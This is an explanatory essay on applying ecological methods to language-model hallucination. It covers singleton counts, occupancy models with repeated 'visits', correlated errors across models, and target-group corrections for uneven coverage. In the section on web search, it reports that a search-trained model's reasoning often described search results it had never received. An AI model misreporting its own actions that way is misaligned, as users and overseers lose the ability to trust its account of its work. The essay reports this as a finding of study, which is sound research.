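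The bounds are also weak for small groups. Suppose someone treats the 1,000 mentions of group B as a complete training set. In the 2024 version, the term 7/√n is then 22 percentage points. This lowers the guaranteed hallucination rate from 40% to at most 18% for group B, and to zero for group A. In the 2025 version, the corresponding term is above 100% for 1,000 examples and about 33% for 100,000. The singleton share may still be a useful estimate at these sizes, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

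Neither theorem rules out a model that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It isn't calibrated in their sense, because it doesn't reproduce the source's mix of text. Post-training can move a model toward abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, though tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage this.

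Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model doesn't have to be calibrated to hallucinate. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that generates anything new will almost certainly generate some falsehoods, and more training data won't prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating. In simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, hallucination closely tracked innovation. However, the judges in that test assessed only whether a text could be a review, not whether its claims were true.

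### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed well below the share of singletons because miscalibration rose too.

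They then trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. The share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again the models hallucinated less when that share was lower.

The theorem also implies that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns took a training set with 27.65% singletons and repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it was before the repetition began, whereas ordinary training would have raised it slightly. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

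Repetition probably works by making a model favor the facts it has seen most often. It doesn't teach the model anything about other facts, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't mean a coverage gap has closed. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. All four models are old and small, and the biographies follow a few fixed templates, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown.

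### When unseen facts can be guessed

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for statements about a person's lunch or birthday, but not for statements about whether a town has a library. A model can predict that reasonably well from the town's size and country.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied unseen facts of this kind in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties, and tested them on materials that first appeared in a database after the date of the training data. They varied the share of singletons, here combinations of elements that appeared once in the training set, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The models got more of the new materials exactly right as the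 share of singletons rose. The same was true of a second task, editing DNA sequences.

The effect remained when every training set had 10,000 examples from the same number of chemical systems, so variety alone doesn't explain it. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, more singletons led to more false formulas as well as more correct ones.

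Uzunoglu and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. If a model's plausible unseen statements have an average probability γ (gamma) of being true, it produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for every false one. For libraries, γ is close to the prior ψ in the updating rule. If 90% of comparable towns have a library, a model that always guesses "yes" is right nine times for each time it is wrong, however many singletons the corpus contains. One reason to be careful about removing rarely stated facts from training data to reduce hallucination is that those facts may also help a model guess correctly about places the data don't cover.

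Evidence on whether models do worse on rare facts is mixed. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote particular academic papers, using citation counts as a stand-in for how often each paper appears in training data. Hallucination fell as citations rose, across models and disciplines. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models made up a code for it. Such records are mostly private, so these counts may be a poor guide to how often the concepts and their codes appear in training data.

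### Knowledge that a model has but has not shown

Good–Turing methods can also estimate, from a model's answers, how much it could produce but hasn't yet. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* with a method they call KnowSum. They asked each of nine models to list 20 mathematical theorems, and repeated the request 30,000 times. They discarded any answer they couldn't find in reference works, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. From the counts of the rarest theorems, they estimated how many more would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

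ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the older ChatGPT-3.5 named 868. But ChatGPT-4o named more of its theorems only rarely, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. The gap between the number named and the estimated total was wider for diseases, where one Llama model named 1,777 and had an estimated total of 7,564. These models are all old now, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

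The larger estimates need caution because they go far beyond the range in which the method was tested. Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted what was in it, which worked well up to three times the size of the visible sample. The published totals are forecasts at 100 times the sample size. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such forecasts can be reliable only up to a factor proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and the logarithm of 600,000 answers is about 13. At a factor of 100, their error bound is too loose to be useful.

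The estimate also depends on merging different wordings of the same fact. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used Good–Turing estimates on model outputs without merging all paraphrases. Each unmerged paraphrase can be counted as a new singleton, so the paper treats its estimates as upper limits.

A developer could repeatedly ask a model to name public libraries in southern Chad. If new and genuine ones kept appearing, the model had learned about more libraries than its first answers showed. This would help distinguish a failure of recall from a sparse record, but checking the answers would require a reliable list of libraries, which may not exist where the record is sparse.

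### What the estimate leaves out

Good–Turing estimates what more text from the same source would add, so the missing mass excludes facts that the source never states. Suppose the people who write web pages about a region cover only 100 of its 200 villages. A large enough corpus of their pages will mention every library in those 100 villages several times. The singletons will disappear, the accumulation curve will go flat, and the missing mass will be close to zero, even though the corpus has nothing on half the villages. Similarly, the curve from daytime butterfly trapping can go flat without including any of the moths that fly only at night.

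The theorems about hallucination have the same limit. Das and Srivastava explain that a "fact" in this framework is any statement the source might produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. By that definition, a model would be hallucinating if it correctly said that a village had a library that no web page mentions.

Copied text causes a different error. If another website copies all 1,000 mentions of libraries in group B, the corpus has 2,000 mentions and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass falls from 40% to zero even though the corpus contains no new libraries. Removing duplicate pages restores the original estimate, but news stories that several papers have reworded are harder to detect. Counting websites instead of mentions would help, so that a library is a singleton if only one site mentions it. The Malaysian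 snail survey similarly counted the plots where each species was found rather than individual snails.

Spelling variants and translations have the opposite effect. If one page calls a library "Bibliothèque municipale" and another calls it "the town library", a program may count one library as two singletons. Microbiologists have the same problem when errors in reading DNA add species that don't exist to their counts. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* estimates the true number of singletons from the species seen more than once. This correction might work for text, but only if errors rarely produce the same false fact twice, whereas websites often copy each other's mistakes.

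### When estimates for each group are useful

Despite these problems, a high share of singletons is a useful warning. If 40% of the mentions in a group are still singletons after careful merging, the corpus clearly doesn't cover even everything people have written, and a model should be slow to answer "no". A low share is much weaker evidence that the corpus is complete, because the share would also be low if the writers had ignored half the villages.

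The estimates are most useful for comparing groups that depend on similar sources, such as two French-speaking regions that both have local newspapers online. They can also help a developer decide where to collect more text. More pages from the same sites would add many new facts for group B but few for group A, so for group A the developer would do better to look for a new kind of source, such as municipal records.

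A single town will rarely have enough mentions to estimate how much the corpus has missed about it. If a corpus contains three facts about a town in Chad, each stated once, the estimated missing mass is 100%, and if it contains none, the estimate can't be calculated. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* notes that Good's method assumes a random sample, and three facts from one report on flooding are far from a random sample of what people write about a town. The estimate would have to combine data from many similar towns.

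Using singleton shares to decide where a model should answer "unknown" is so far an inference from ecology. The experiments on singletons used training sets that the researchers had built themselves, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared. In a web corpus, someone would first have to extract the facts and identify duplicates. A trial could start with a country that has an official register of libraries and compare the number of libraries missing from the corpus with the number estimated from the singletons.

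## Telling absence from non-detection by looking more than once

To judge how much a missing record means, you need to know the probability of detecting a species where it is present. Hefley, Tyre and colleagues (2013), in *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, developed a correction for chance sightings of whooping cranes, and they stress that presence-only records like these contain no information about that probability. Sightings in ten places could mean that cranes live in ten places and are easy to spot, or that they live in 100 and are hard to spot. Ecologists can find out which by visiting the same places several times.

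### Two visits to 100 ponds

Suppose someone listens for toads at 100 ponds on two nights. They hear toads on both nights at 10 ponds, only on the first night at 10, only on the second night at 10, and on neither night at 70.

The listener heard toads at 20 ponds on the first night and again at 10 of those on the second. So when a pond has toads, the listener hears them on about half of visits and misses them on both nights about a quarter of the time. The 30 ponds where the listener heard toads on either night are therefore about three quarters of the ponds that have them, which makes about 40 in total. About 10 of the 70 silent ponds, or one in seven, have toads.

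MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, turned this reasoning into a general method, now called an occupancy model. Each site has a detection history, with a 1 for each visit that found the species and a 0 for each that didn't. As before, ψ is the probability that the species is present and p is the detection probability, which may differ between visits. A site with the history 01010 must have the species, so the probability of that history is:

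ψ(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₃)p₄(1 − p₅)

The probability of the history 00000 also has to allow for absence:

ψ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅) + (1 − ψ)

With ψ = 0.4 and p = 0.3 on every visit, the first history has a probability of about 0.012. The second has a probability of 0.067 + 0.6 = 0.667, so the chance that a site with this history has the species is 0.067/0.667, or 10%. The updating rule gives the same answer, but it can only be used when ψ and p are already known. An occupancy model estimates both from the data. A computer finds the values of ψ and p that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the sites' histories.

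Both ψ and p can also vary. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) uses the same basic model for species that software detects in sound recordings and camera-trap photos. There, ψ varies with features of the site, such as elevation, and p with features of the visit, such as the time of day. For libraries, ψ might depend on a town's population and p on the language of the documents.

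### Toads and peepers in Maryland

MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on 32 wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers listened for three minutes after sundown in 2000. Of the 29 sites visited during the period they analyzed, volunteers heard American toads at 10, or 34%. The model estimated that toads were present at 49%. For spring peepers, small frogs that volunteers detected much more reliably, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where volunteers heard them.

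The toad estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Because nobody knew the true share, MacKenzie and colleagues checked the method's accuracy on simulated surveys with known answers. The estimates were reasonably unbiased when p was at least 0.3 and each site had five or more visits. With two visits, p had to be at least 0.5. When p was low, the estimate of ψ sometimes rose to nearly 1, because the data gave little basis for distinguishing empty sites from sites where every visit had missed the species. The researchers advise distrusting an estimate near 1 if p is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits.

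That is a serious limit for thinly documented towns, where p may be well below 0.15.

### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that sites are closed, meaning that none gains or loses the species during the survey. MacKenzie and colleagues made this more plausible by using only the dates between the first and last time anyone heard each species. A corpus can violate the assumption because it can cover decades. If a library opened in 2015, a page from 2010 couldn't have mentioned it, but the method would count that page as a miss. The estimate of p would then be too low, and the estimated number of towns with libraries could be too high.

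Visits also have to be independent. Suppose the second night's listener at the 100 ponds copies the first night's notes. The records will show toads on both nights at 20 ponds and on neither night at 80. The occupancy model will estimate p as 1 and ψ as 0.2, so all 80 silent ponds will look empty, although 20 of them have toads. In a language model, the same error would lead to over-closure, an unsupported "no".

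A similar error occurs if some sites are much harder to survey than others for reasons the model leaves out. If half the libraries in a region have websites and nobody has ever written about the rest, repeated searches will keep finding only the half with websites. The estimate of p will be high, and the undocumented libraries will count as absent.

Finally, the basic method assumes that nobody records a species where it is absent. One false record makes a site count as certainly occupied. This assumption is especially doubtful for language models, which invent facts.

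### Allowing for false records

Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, split the detection probability in two. They write p₁₁ for the chance of recording the species where it is present and p₁₀ for the chance of recording it where it is absent. The history 01010 can then also come from an empty site. If both chances are the same on every visit, its probability is:

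ψ p₁₁²(1 − p₁₁)³ + (1 − ψ) p₁₀²(1 − p₁₀)³

If ψ = 0.4, p₁₁ = 0.3 and p₁₀ = 0.03, one record in five visits leaves a 36% chance that the site is empty, and two records leave a 4% chance.

More visits make the basic model's error worse, because every visit is another chance of a false record. If that chance (p₁₀) is 0.03 per visit, an empty site has a 26% chance of at least one false record after ten visits and a 60% chance after 30. Miller and colleagues tested the basic model on data from an experiment that played frog calls through loudspeakers, so they knew which sites were "occupied". The model overestimated the number of occupied sites by nearly 80%. In a field survey, they estimated that p₁₀ was 0.027 for pickerel frogs. Allowing for false records more than halved the estimated share of sites with these frogs, but the field data favored the corrected model only slightly.

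Repeated records of one kind are often not enough to separate p₁₀ from p₁₁. Miller and colleagues therefore used some records they could treat as certain, such as loud choruses, alongside uncertain ones, such as a few faint calls. At some sites, other people also caught the frogs and identified them by hand. These checks needn't cover every site, as long as the checked sites are representative. Similarly, a developer could ask a language model about libraries in 500 towns and check its answers for a random 50 by telephoning the town halls.

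For language models, p₁₀ may be much higher than for frog surveys. If it is 0.16 and the other values are unchanged, one "yes" in five tries gives a 38% chance that the library exists. This is slightly below the 40% prior because the four other answers lower the probability more than the "yes" raises it.

### Asking the same model again

In an occupancy model for libraries, the sites would be towns, and a visit could be asking a language model whether a town has a library. This use of occupancy models is so far an inference from ecology, but researchers have measured how much language models' answers and errors have in common.

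The simplest way to look again is to sample another answer from the same model. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the words, 21 times per word. A word that a model produces in 10% of attempts still has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 attempts. Even if all 21 attempts fail, the model's success rate could still be as high as about 14% per attempt.

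They then tried 20 more times to elicit English words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts. This recovered 11% of the words, while supplying the first letter recovered 62%. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism", but gave the right word in all 20 attempts when given the first letter. So repeated failure doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. The first-letter cue is unlikely to help with libraries, though, because it recovered only 2% of 300 facts that were not about vocabulary.

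Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. They sampled eight answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter were correct. When they drew eight new answers from one model for each of about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the facts first classed as unknown were classed as unknown again.

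As in the earlier made-up example, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody wrote about a library, a 60% chance that the page then reached the training data, and a 60% chance that the model then recalls the library in any one answer. One answer therefore has an 18% chance of including the library. If ten answers were independent, there would be a 14% chance that all of them missed it. But ten answers from one model depend on the same training data, and there is a 70% chance that the data contain nothing about the library. Repeating the question can't reduce the chance of missing it below 70%.

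| Looks that all find nothing | Chance of this if the library exists | Chance that the library exists, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one model | 82% | 45% |
| Ten answers from one model | 70% | 41% |
| One answer from each of ten models | 51% | 34% |
| Ten independent looks | 14% | 12% |
| Ten answers from one model, and a separate archive that lists 80% of libraries | 14% | 12% |

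The third row assumes that each of the ten models trained on a different sample of the web, so they share only the 50% chance that nobody wrote about the library. Real models' training data overlap more than that.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two:

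N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the example, the correlation between two answers from one model is 0.51, so ten answers provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. No number of answers would provide more information than two independent ones.

### Asking in another language

Asking in Arabic after asking in French can help a model recall something, but it doesn't change the training data. In the example, asking again could raise the 60% chance of recall, but it could not change the 70% chance that the training data don't mention the library.

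Language can greatly affect the answers. Gemma-4-12B reliably recalled 6.5% of the facts that Aijaz and colleagues asked about in Arabic and 10% in English. Llama-3.1-8B answered "I don't know" for 52% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5% in English, although most of the facts were unknown to it in both languages. Multilingual methods for abstention therefore need care, because an "I don't know" in one language and a confident answer in another may reflect the model's tendency to abstain in each language more than its knowledge.

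### Asking other models

A different model is a better second look, since its training data may differ. But models often fail on the same questions. For each of the five models Aijaz and colleagues tested, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the language. For two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75–91% of those unknown to at least one. Much of that overlap is unavoidable when each model misses so many facts. Two models that each failed on a random 90% of facts would overlap by 82%. In the Arabic comparisons, the overlap was 7–29 percentage points higher than chance would produce.

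All of these facts are in Arabic Wikipedia, so a lack of written records can't explain the shared failures. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the cause is a gap in the models' training data, but they didn't inspect the data. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may get more of the facts right.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the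 errors of nine models, which makes the nine together worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error in rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around its average for each question. But different models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging many answers removes the random variation and leaves the shared error.

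A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that only a few models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When the question is whether something exists, one well-supported "yes" should often outweigh many failures to find it. Some of the 98.4% must be luck, however, because the questions were multiple-choice and 15 models had a chance to guess correctly.

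### A question that every model failed

Comparing models can still help distinguish a gap in one model from a wider one. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) put 99 yes-or-no questions to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in English and Chinese. The questions, based on published research, were about nine ethnic groups who live on both sides of China's border with Southeast Asia and their ties across it.

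GPT-5.1 failed about 9% of the time and DeepSeek about 31%. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one question in 1,000 would have failed with both models in both languages. In fact, 3 of the 99 did. The researchers then looked at the results for three more models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, again in both languages:

| Question | First two models | Three more models |
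|---|---|---|
| Majoi Shingra, the legendary Jingpo/Kachin homeland | Failed 4 of 4 | Failed 2 of 6 |
| De'ang religion | Failed 4 of 4 | Failed 3 of 6 |
| The Lahu deity G'ui Sha | Failed 4 of 4 | Failed 6 of 6 |

The Jingpo/Kachin and De'ang questions therefore seem to reflect limits of the first two models. Only the Lahu question failed in all ten combinations of model and language, and Sun and colleagues call it the only candidate for a gap common to models' training data. The question came from published research, so the gap doesn't extend to everything people have written. The ten failures could also have happened because the question was ambiguous.

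A single answer is also weak evidence, because a model can guess on a yes-or-no question. When Sun and colleagues asked the first two models each question three times, all three answers matched in 84% of cases, but in only 72% for DeepSeek in Chinese. In four cases, both models were wrong in Chinese and right in English. One failure in one language is therefore not enough to show a gap in a model's knowledge, let alone in the record.

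### Searching a separate archive

The best second look comes from a source that different people compiled for a different reason, such as a charity's list of the libraries it has supplied with books. Suppose 30 of a region's libraries appear in a web corpus, 20 appear in the charity's list, and 10 appear in both. The corpus contains half of the charity's libraries, so its detection probability is about 0.5 and the region has about 30 / 0.5 = 60 libraries. This is the same calculation as for the two nights at the ponds, except that each source has its own detection probability.

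The estimate of 60 depends on the two sources being independent. If the charity and the people who write web pages both favor large towns, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If the charity chose towns because they had no web presence, the estimate will be too high. Copying is the worst case, because a directory that took its entries from the web corpus would make the corpus appear complete.

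### When a web search finds nothing

When a model searches the web and finds nothing, the empty result is one more non-detection, and the search has its own detection probability. Suppose a search would find 95% of libraries in Massachusetts but only 15% in southern Chad. If the chance of a library was 50% before the search, an empty result lowers it to 5% in Massachusetts and to 46% in southern Chad.

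However, many search tools always return the closest passages they have, even when none contains an answer, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out. The researchers took 557 questions, deleted the passages that answered them from an index of Wikipedia, and let models search it. In some trials, the tool instead returned a short message that it had found nothing reliable.

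The message raised the average abstention rate of two Qwen3 models from 23% to 97% of the questions, and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 28% to 57%. A warning placed above irrelevant passages had almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rarely abstained. They answered from memory instead, correctly on 39% of the questions. Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost always gave a wrong answer, and its reasoning often described search results it had never received.

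In those trials, the researchers knew which searches had failed, but a real tool has to detect failed searches itself. Simple detectors, set to reject about 5% of good searches, caught failures on only 16–39% of the unanswerable questions for the smaller Qwen3 model. A language model acting as judge caught them on 61–71% but also rejected at least one search on about 30% of the answerable questions.

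Models can also give a failed search too much weight. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all the supporting documents from a search index, and every model tested then did worse with the search tool than without it. When a search has a low detection probability, finding nothing should hardly change a model's confidence in an answer it already had.

A developer can estimate that probability by running the same search for libraries that are known to exist. If the search finds 3 out of 20 in southern Chad, p is about 0.15. This estimate is probably too high for the region's other libraries, because the ones a developer can list in advance tend to be better documented.

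## Judging silence against the record of similar subjects

A developer who can list 20 libraries in a region can easily test how often a search finds them, but for many subjects nobody has such a list. Ecologists deal with a similar problem by using a target group, a set of species that the same people record in the same way. If birdwatchers have reported 40 kinds of bird from a marsh but never a bittern, that is some evidence that no bittern lives there. If they have reported no birds at all, they have probably never visited the marsh.

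Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) used this idea in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* to correct species distribution models, which predict where a species lives from environmental features such as rainfall and elevation.

### How a species model learns where people looked

A species model built from presence-only data usually compares the records with background points, which are sites drawn at random from the whole region. These points show what environments the region contains. They aren't meant to be absences, and the species may live at some of them. If 80% of a plant's records come from wet forest but only 20% of the background points do, the model infers that the plant prefers wet forest.

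That inference is sound only if people searched all environments equally. Phillips and colleagues describe a region where the roads follow ridges and the towns stand on the most fertile soil. People record a widespread species mainly beside roads and near towns, so the model associates the species with ridges and fertile soil only because people go there.

Suppose half of a region is ridge and half is valley, and a plant grows at 20% of the sites in each. Botanists search 100 ridge sites and 10 valley sites, and find the plant at 20 ridge sites and 2 valley sites. The model then compares these 22 records with 110 random background points, 55 from each half.

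| | Ridge | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the plant | 20 | 2 |
| Random background points | 55 | 55 |
| Records as a share of all points | 27% | 4% |
| Searched sites used as background | 100 | 10 |
| Records as a share of all points | 17% | 17% |

With random background points, ridges look about seven times better for the plant than valleys. If the background is instead the 110 sites that the botanists searched, ridges and valleys correctly come out equal. The bias cancels because the records and the background now overrepresent ridges to the same degree.

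Phillips and colleagues also invented a species in Ontario and simulated searches 50 times heavier in the south than in the north. Predictions from a model built with presence-only records and random background points were only weakly related to the species' true distribution. Predictions from a model that also used the recorded absences stayed close to the true distribution, despite the same uneven searching. They note that search intensity in real collections can vary by a factor of tens of thousands.

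### The formula and its condition

Let x be the environment at a site, and let q be the share of the model's points that are records of the species. The rest are background points from searched sites. At sites with environment x, the model estimates what share of the points are records:

q × P(x given present) / [q × P(x given present) + (1 − q) × P(x)]

All of these probabilities refer to searched sites. By Bayes' theorem, P(x) divided by P(x given present) equals P(present) divided by P(present given x). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by q × P(x given present) then gives the main result:

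fitted value = 1 / (1 + r′ / P(present given x))

Here r′ is (1 − q)/q times the share of searched sites that have the species, and it is the same for every environment. In the example, q is 22/132, or one sixth, so r′ is 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the fitted value is 1/(1 + 1/0.2), or 17%.

The fitted value always rises when the probability of presence rises, so the model ranks environments correctly. But the fitted value is not a probability of presence. If the plant grew at 40% of valley sites instead of 20%, the fitted value for valleys would rise only from 17% to 29%. Turning the ranking into probabilities requires an outside estimate of how common the species is.

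The result also requires that, among sites with the same environment, whether people searched is independent of whether the species is present. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a plant that colonizes disturbed ground. It is unusually common beside roads, where people look, so the condition fails unless the model includes disturbance as an environmental variable. Libraries could break the condition too, because a library may advertise events and attract local historians, which adds to the text about its town. Well-documented towns would then have more libraries than other towns of the same size and wealth, and a model fitted to them would overestimate the number of libraries elsewhere.

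In practice, ecologists rarely know which sites people searched. Phillips and colleagues therefore use every site with a record of any species in the target group as the background. For a bird species, that means every site where someone recorded any bird.

### The test on 226 species

Phillips and colleagues tried this on 226 species of plants, birds, mammals and reptiles from six regions: two in Australia, and one each in Canada, New Zealand, South America and Switzerland. Half the species had 57 records or fewer. The researchers fitted four kinds of model to presence-only data and tested them on separate surveys that had recorded absences as well. (With presence-only test data, random background points would have appeared to do better.) The average AUROC rose for all four:

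| Model | Random background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Generalized additive models | 0.699 | 0.737 |
| Multivariate adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |

Maxent, a widely used program, finds the most even distribution across a region that still fits the records. The choice of background points produced gains of 0.03 or 0.04 and affected accuracy slightly more than the choice among the four models did.

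The gains were largest where the records were most biased. Across ten target groups, Maxent's improvement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the estimated bias. In South America, two of the models did slightly worse with the correction, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The most extreme case was the Golden-crowned Kinglet, a small bird that lives in old conifer forests across Ontario, while most of the province's birdwatchers live in the south. With random background points, Maxent tended to give higher scores to places without kinglets, so its AUROC was 0.34, worse than guessing. With target-group background, it was 0.84.

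Some of the improvement may have come from the choice of test sites. The test surveys mostly covered the same kinds of places as the records, so the correction may have helped by concentrating the models on those places. Phillips and colleagues think this contributed to the gains of three of the models, but they think the bias in the records is enough to explain Maxent's gains.

Phillips and colleagues found no benefit in going further and treating a site as a true absence if people recorded other birds there but no kinglet. They tested this on the three models other than Maxent by removing a species' own sites from its background. The average AUROC of boosted regression trees did not change, and the averages for the other two models fell by about 0.005. One likely reason is that collectors often record a species because it turned up somewhere odd, without listing everything else that lives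 there. Similarly, an article about a town's music need not list every instrument, so a developer who used each omission as a training example of "no" would risk teaching the model over-closure.

### Unvisited, or poor in species?

Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, object that the method can't distinguish places that people can't reach from places where the whole target group is scarce. If a mountain has no reptile records, perhaps nobody climbed it or it is too cold for reptiles. They add that the method gives every visited map cell the same weight, whether people went there once or a thousand times. From their data on eucalyptus trees in southeastern Australia, they estimate that collectors had recorded about 3 trees in 1,000 near Sydney and 3 in 10 million in the rugged interior.

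Even so, the method did well on those trees. Fithian and colleagues compared how well several methods predicted survey results in areas held out from training. Target-group background came second, although it had no survey data to learn from. The best was their own method, which pools collectors' records with designed surveys. For *Eucalyptus punctata*, which grows both around Sydney and in the less accessible country to the west, target-group background had an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.896 for the pooled method.

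Both methods assume that collectors' habits affect all the species alike. Fithian and colleagues note that this assumption would fail if the people who record one species live in Sydney and those who record another live in Newcastle. They also found that collectors put more effort into rare species than common ones. The detection probability of a common species is therefore a poor estimate for a rare one, although the difference in effort doesn't distort a map of any one species.

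Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, studied a version that uses every record from the target group as a background point, instead of every site. Heavily visited places then count for more, which deals with the problem of equal weights. With enough data, the estimate for each environment approaches

f / a

where f is how common the species is in that environment and a is how common the target group is there. Sampling effort drops out completely. However, the estimate is right only if the group as a whole is equally common in every environment. Suppose a plant is equally common in lowlands and mountains, but the group is four times as common in the lowlands. The method will then make the plant look four times as common in the mountains.

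In simulations, this error was worse for species that tolerate many environments. Botella and colleagues advise choosing a group that includes the species itself and is plentiful across the widest possible range of conditions. They advise against the method for species that live where most of the group does not. They show how large the error can be, but not how large it usually is. In the test on 226 species, the correction improved the average result, so the groups' own preferences presumably did less harm than uneven searching had.

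### The correction inside a neural network

Those models are much simpler than the neural networks behind chatbots, but a neural network needed the same correction before it outperformed Maxent. In *Applying the Maximum Entropy Principle to Neural Networks Enhances Multi-Species Distribution Models*, Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network called DeepMaxent on data from the same six regions. Without correction, its average AUROC was 0.720, almost the same as Maxent's 0.721. With target-group background, DeepMaxent reached 0.767 and Maxent 0.760. In Ontario, the correction raised DeepMaxent's score from 0.593 to 0.732.

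The training method also mattered. Training the network to predict which species people had recorded at each site gave the best uncorrected score of any method, 0.731, but the correction raised it only to 0.745. Comparing species within a site probably removes some of the effect of how heavily people searched there. Language models learn in a loosely similar way, by predicting which word comes next, but the experiment doesn't show that this reduces the effect of uneven coverage in their training data. Another alternative treated every unrecorded species at a background site as absent. It scored 0.763 with the correction, so this assumption did little harm when people had visited the sites.

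### Silence about an instrument

To apply the idea to text, someone could use documents on similar subjects as the target group and ignore documents on unrelated ones. Suppose we want to know whether musicians in a certain region play the jaw harp, and in other regions where people play it, 1% of documents on local music mention it. Assume first that people in this region do play it. If the region has 50 documents on its music, the probability that none of them mentions the jaw harp is 0.99^50, or 0.61, so we would expect silence whether or not people there play it. If it has 20,000 such documents, the probability is 0.99^20,000, or about 10^−87, so silence would be decisive evidence that they don't.

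The 1% estimate has to come from regions where people play the jaw harp. An average over all regions would be too low, because it would include places that have no jaw harps. The list of regions should come from a source other than the corpus, such as a museum's instrument collection. If the developer finds the regions by searching the corpus for jaw harps, every region on the list will have at least one mention, and the estimate will be too high.

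Applying target groups to a training corpus is so far an inference from ecology, but research on how people learn languages offers a close parallel. English speakers say "She told him the story" but rarely "She explained him the story". Children learn to avoid the second pattern though hardly anyone tells them it is wrong, so they must learn partly from not hearing it. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when such an omission is informative.

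Zhao separates the chance that an occasion for an expression arises from the chance that a speaker then chooses it. An expression occurs 21% of the time if occasions arise 35% of the time and speakers choose it on 60% of them, or if occasions arise 70% of the time and speakers choose it on 30% of them. Telling these cases apart requires counting the occasions as well as the occurrences. For mentions of a jaw harp, the occasions to count are the documents on local music.

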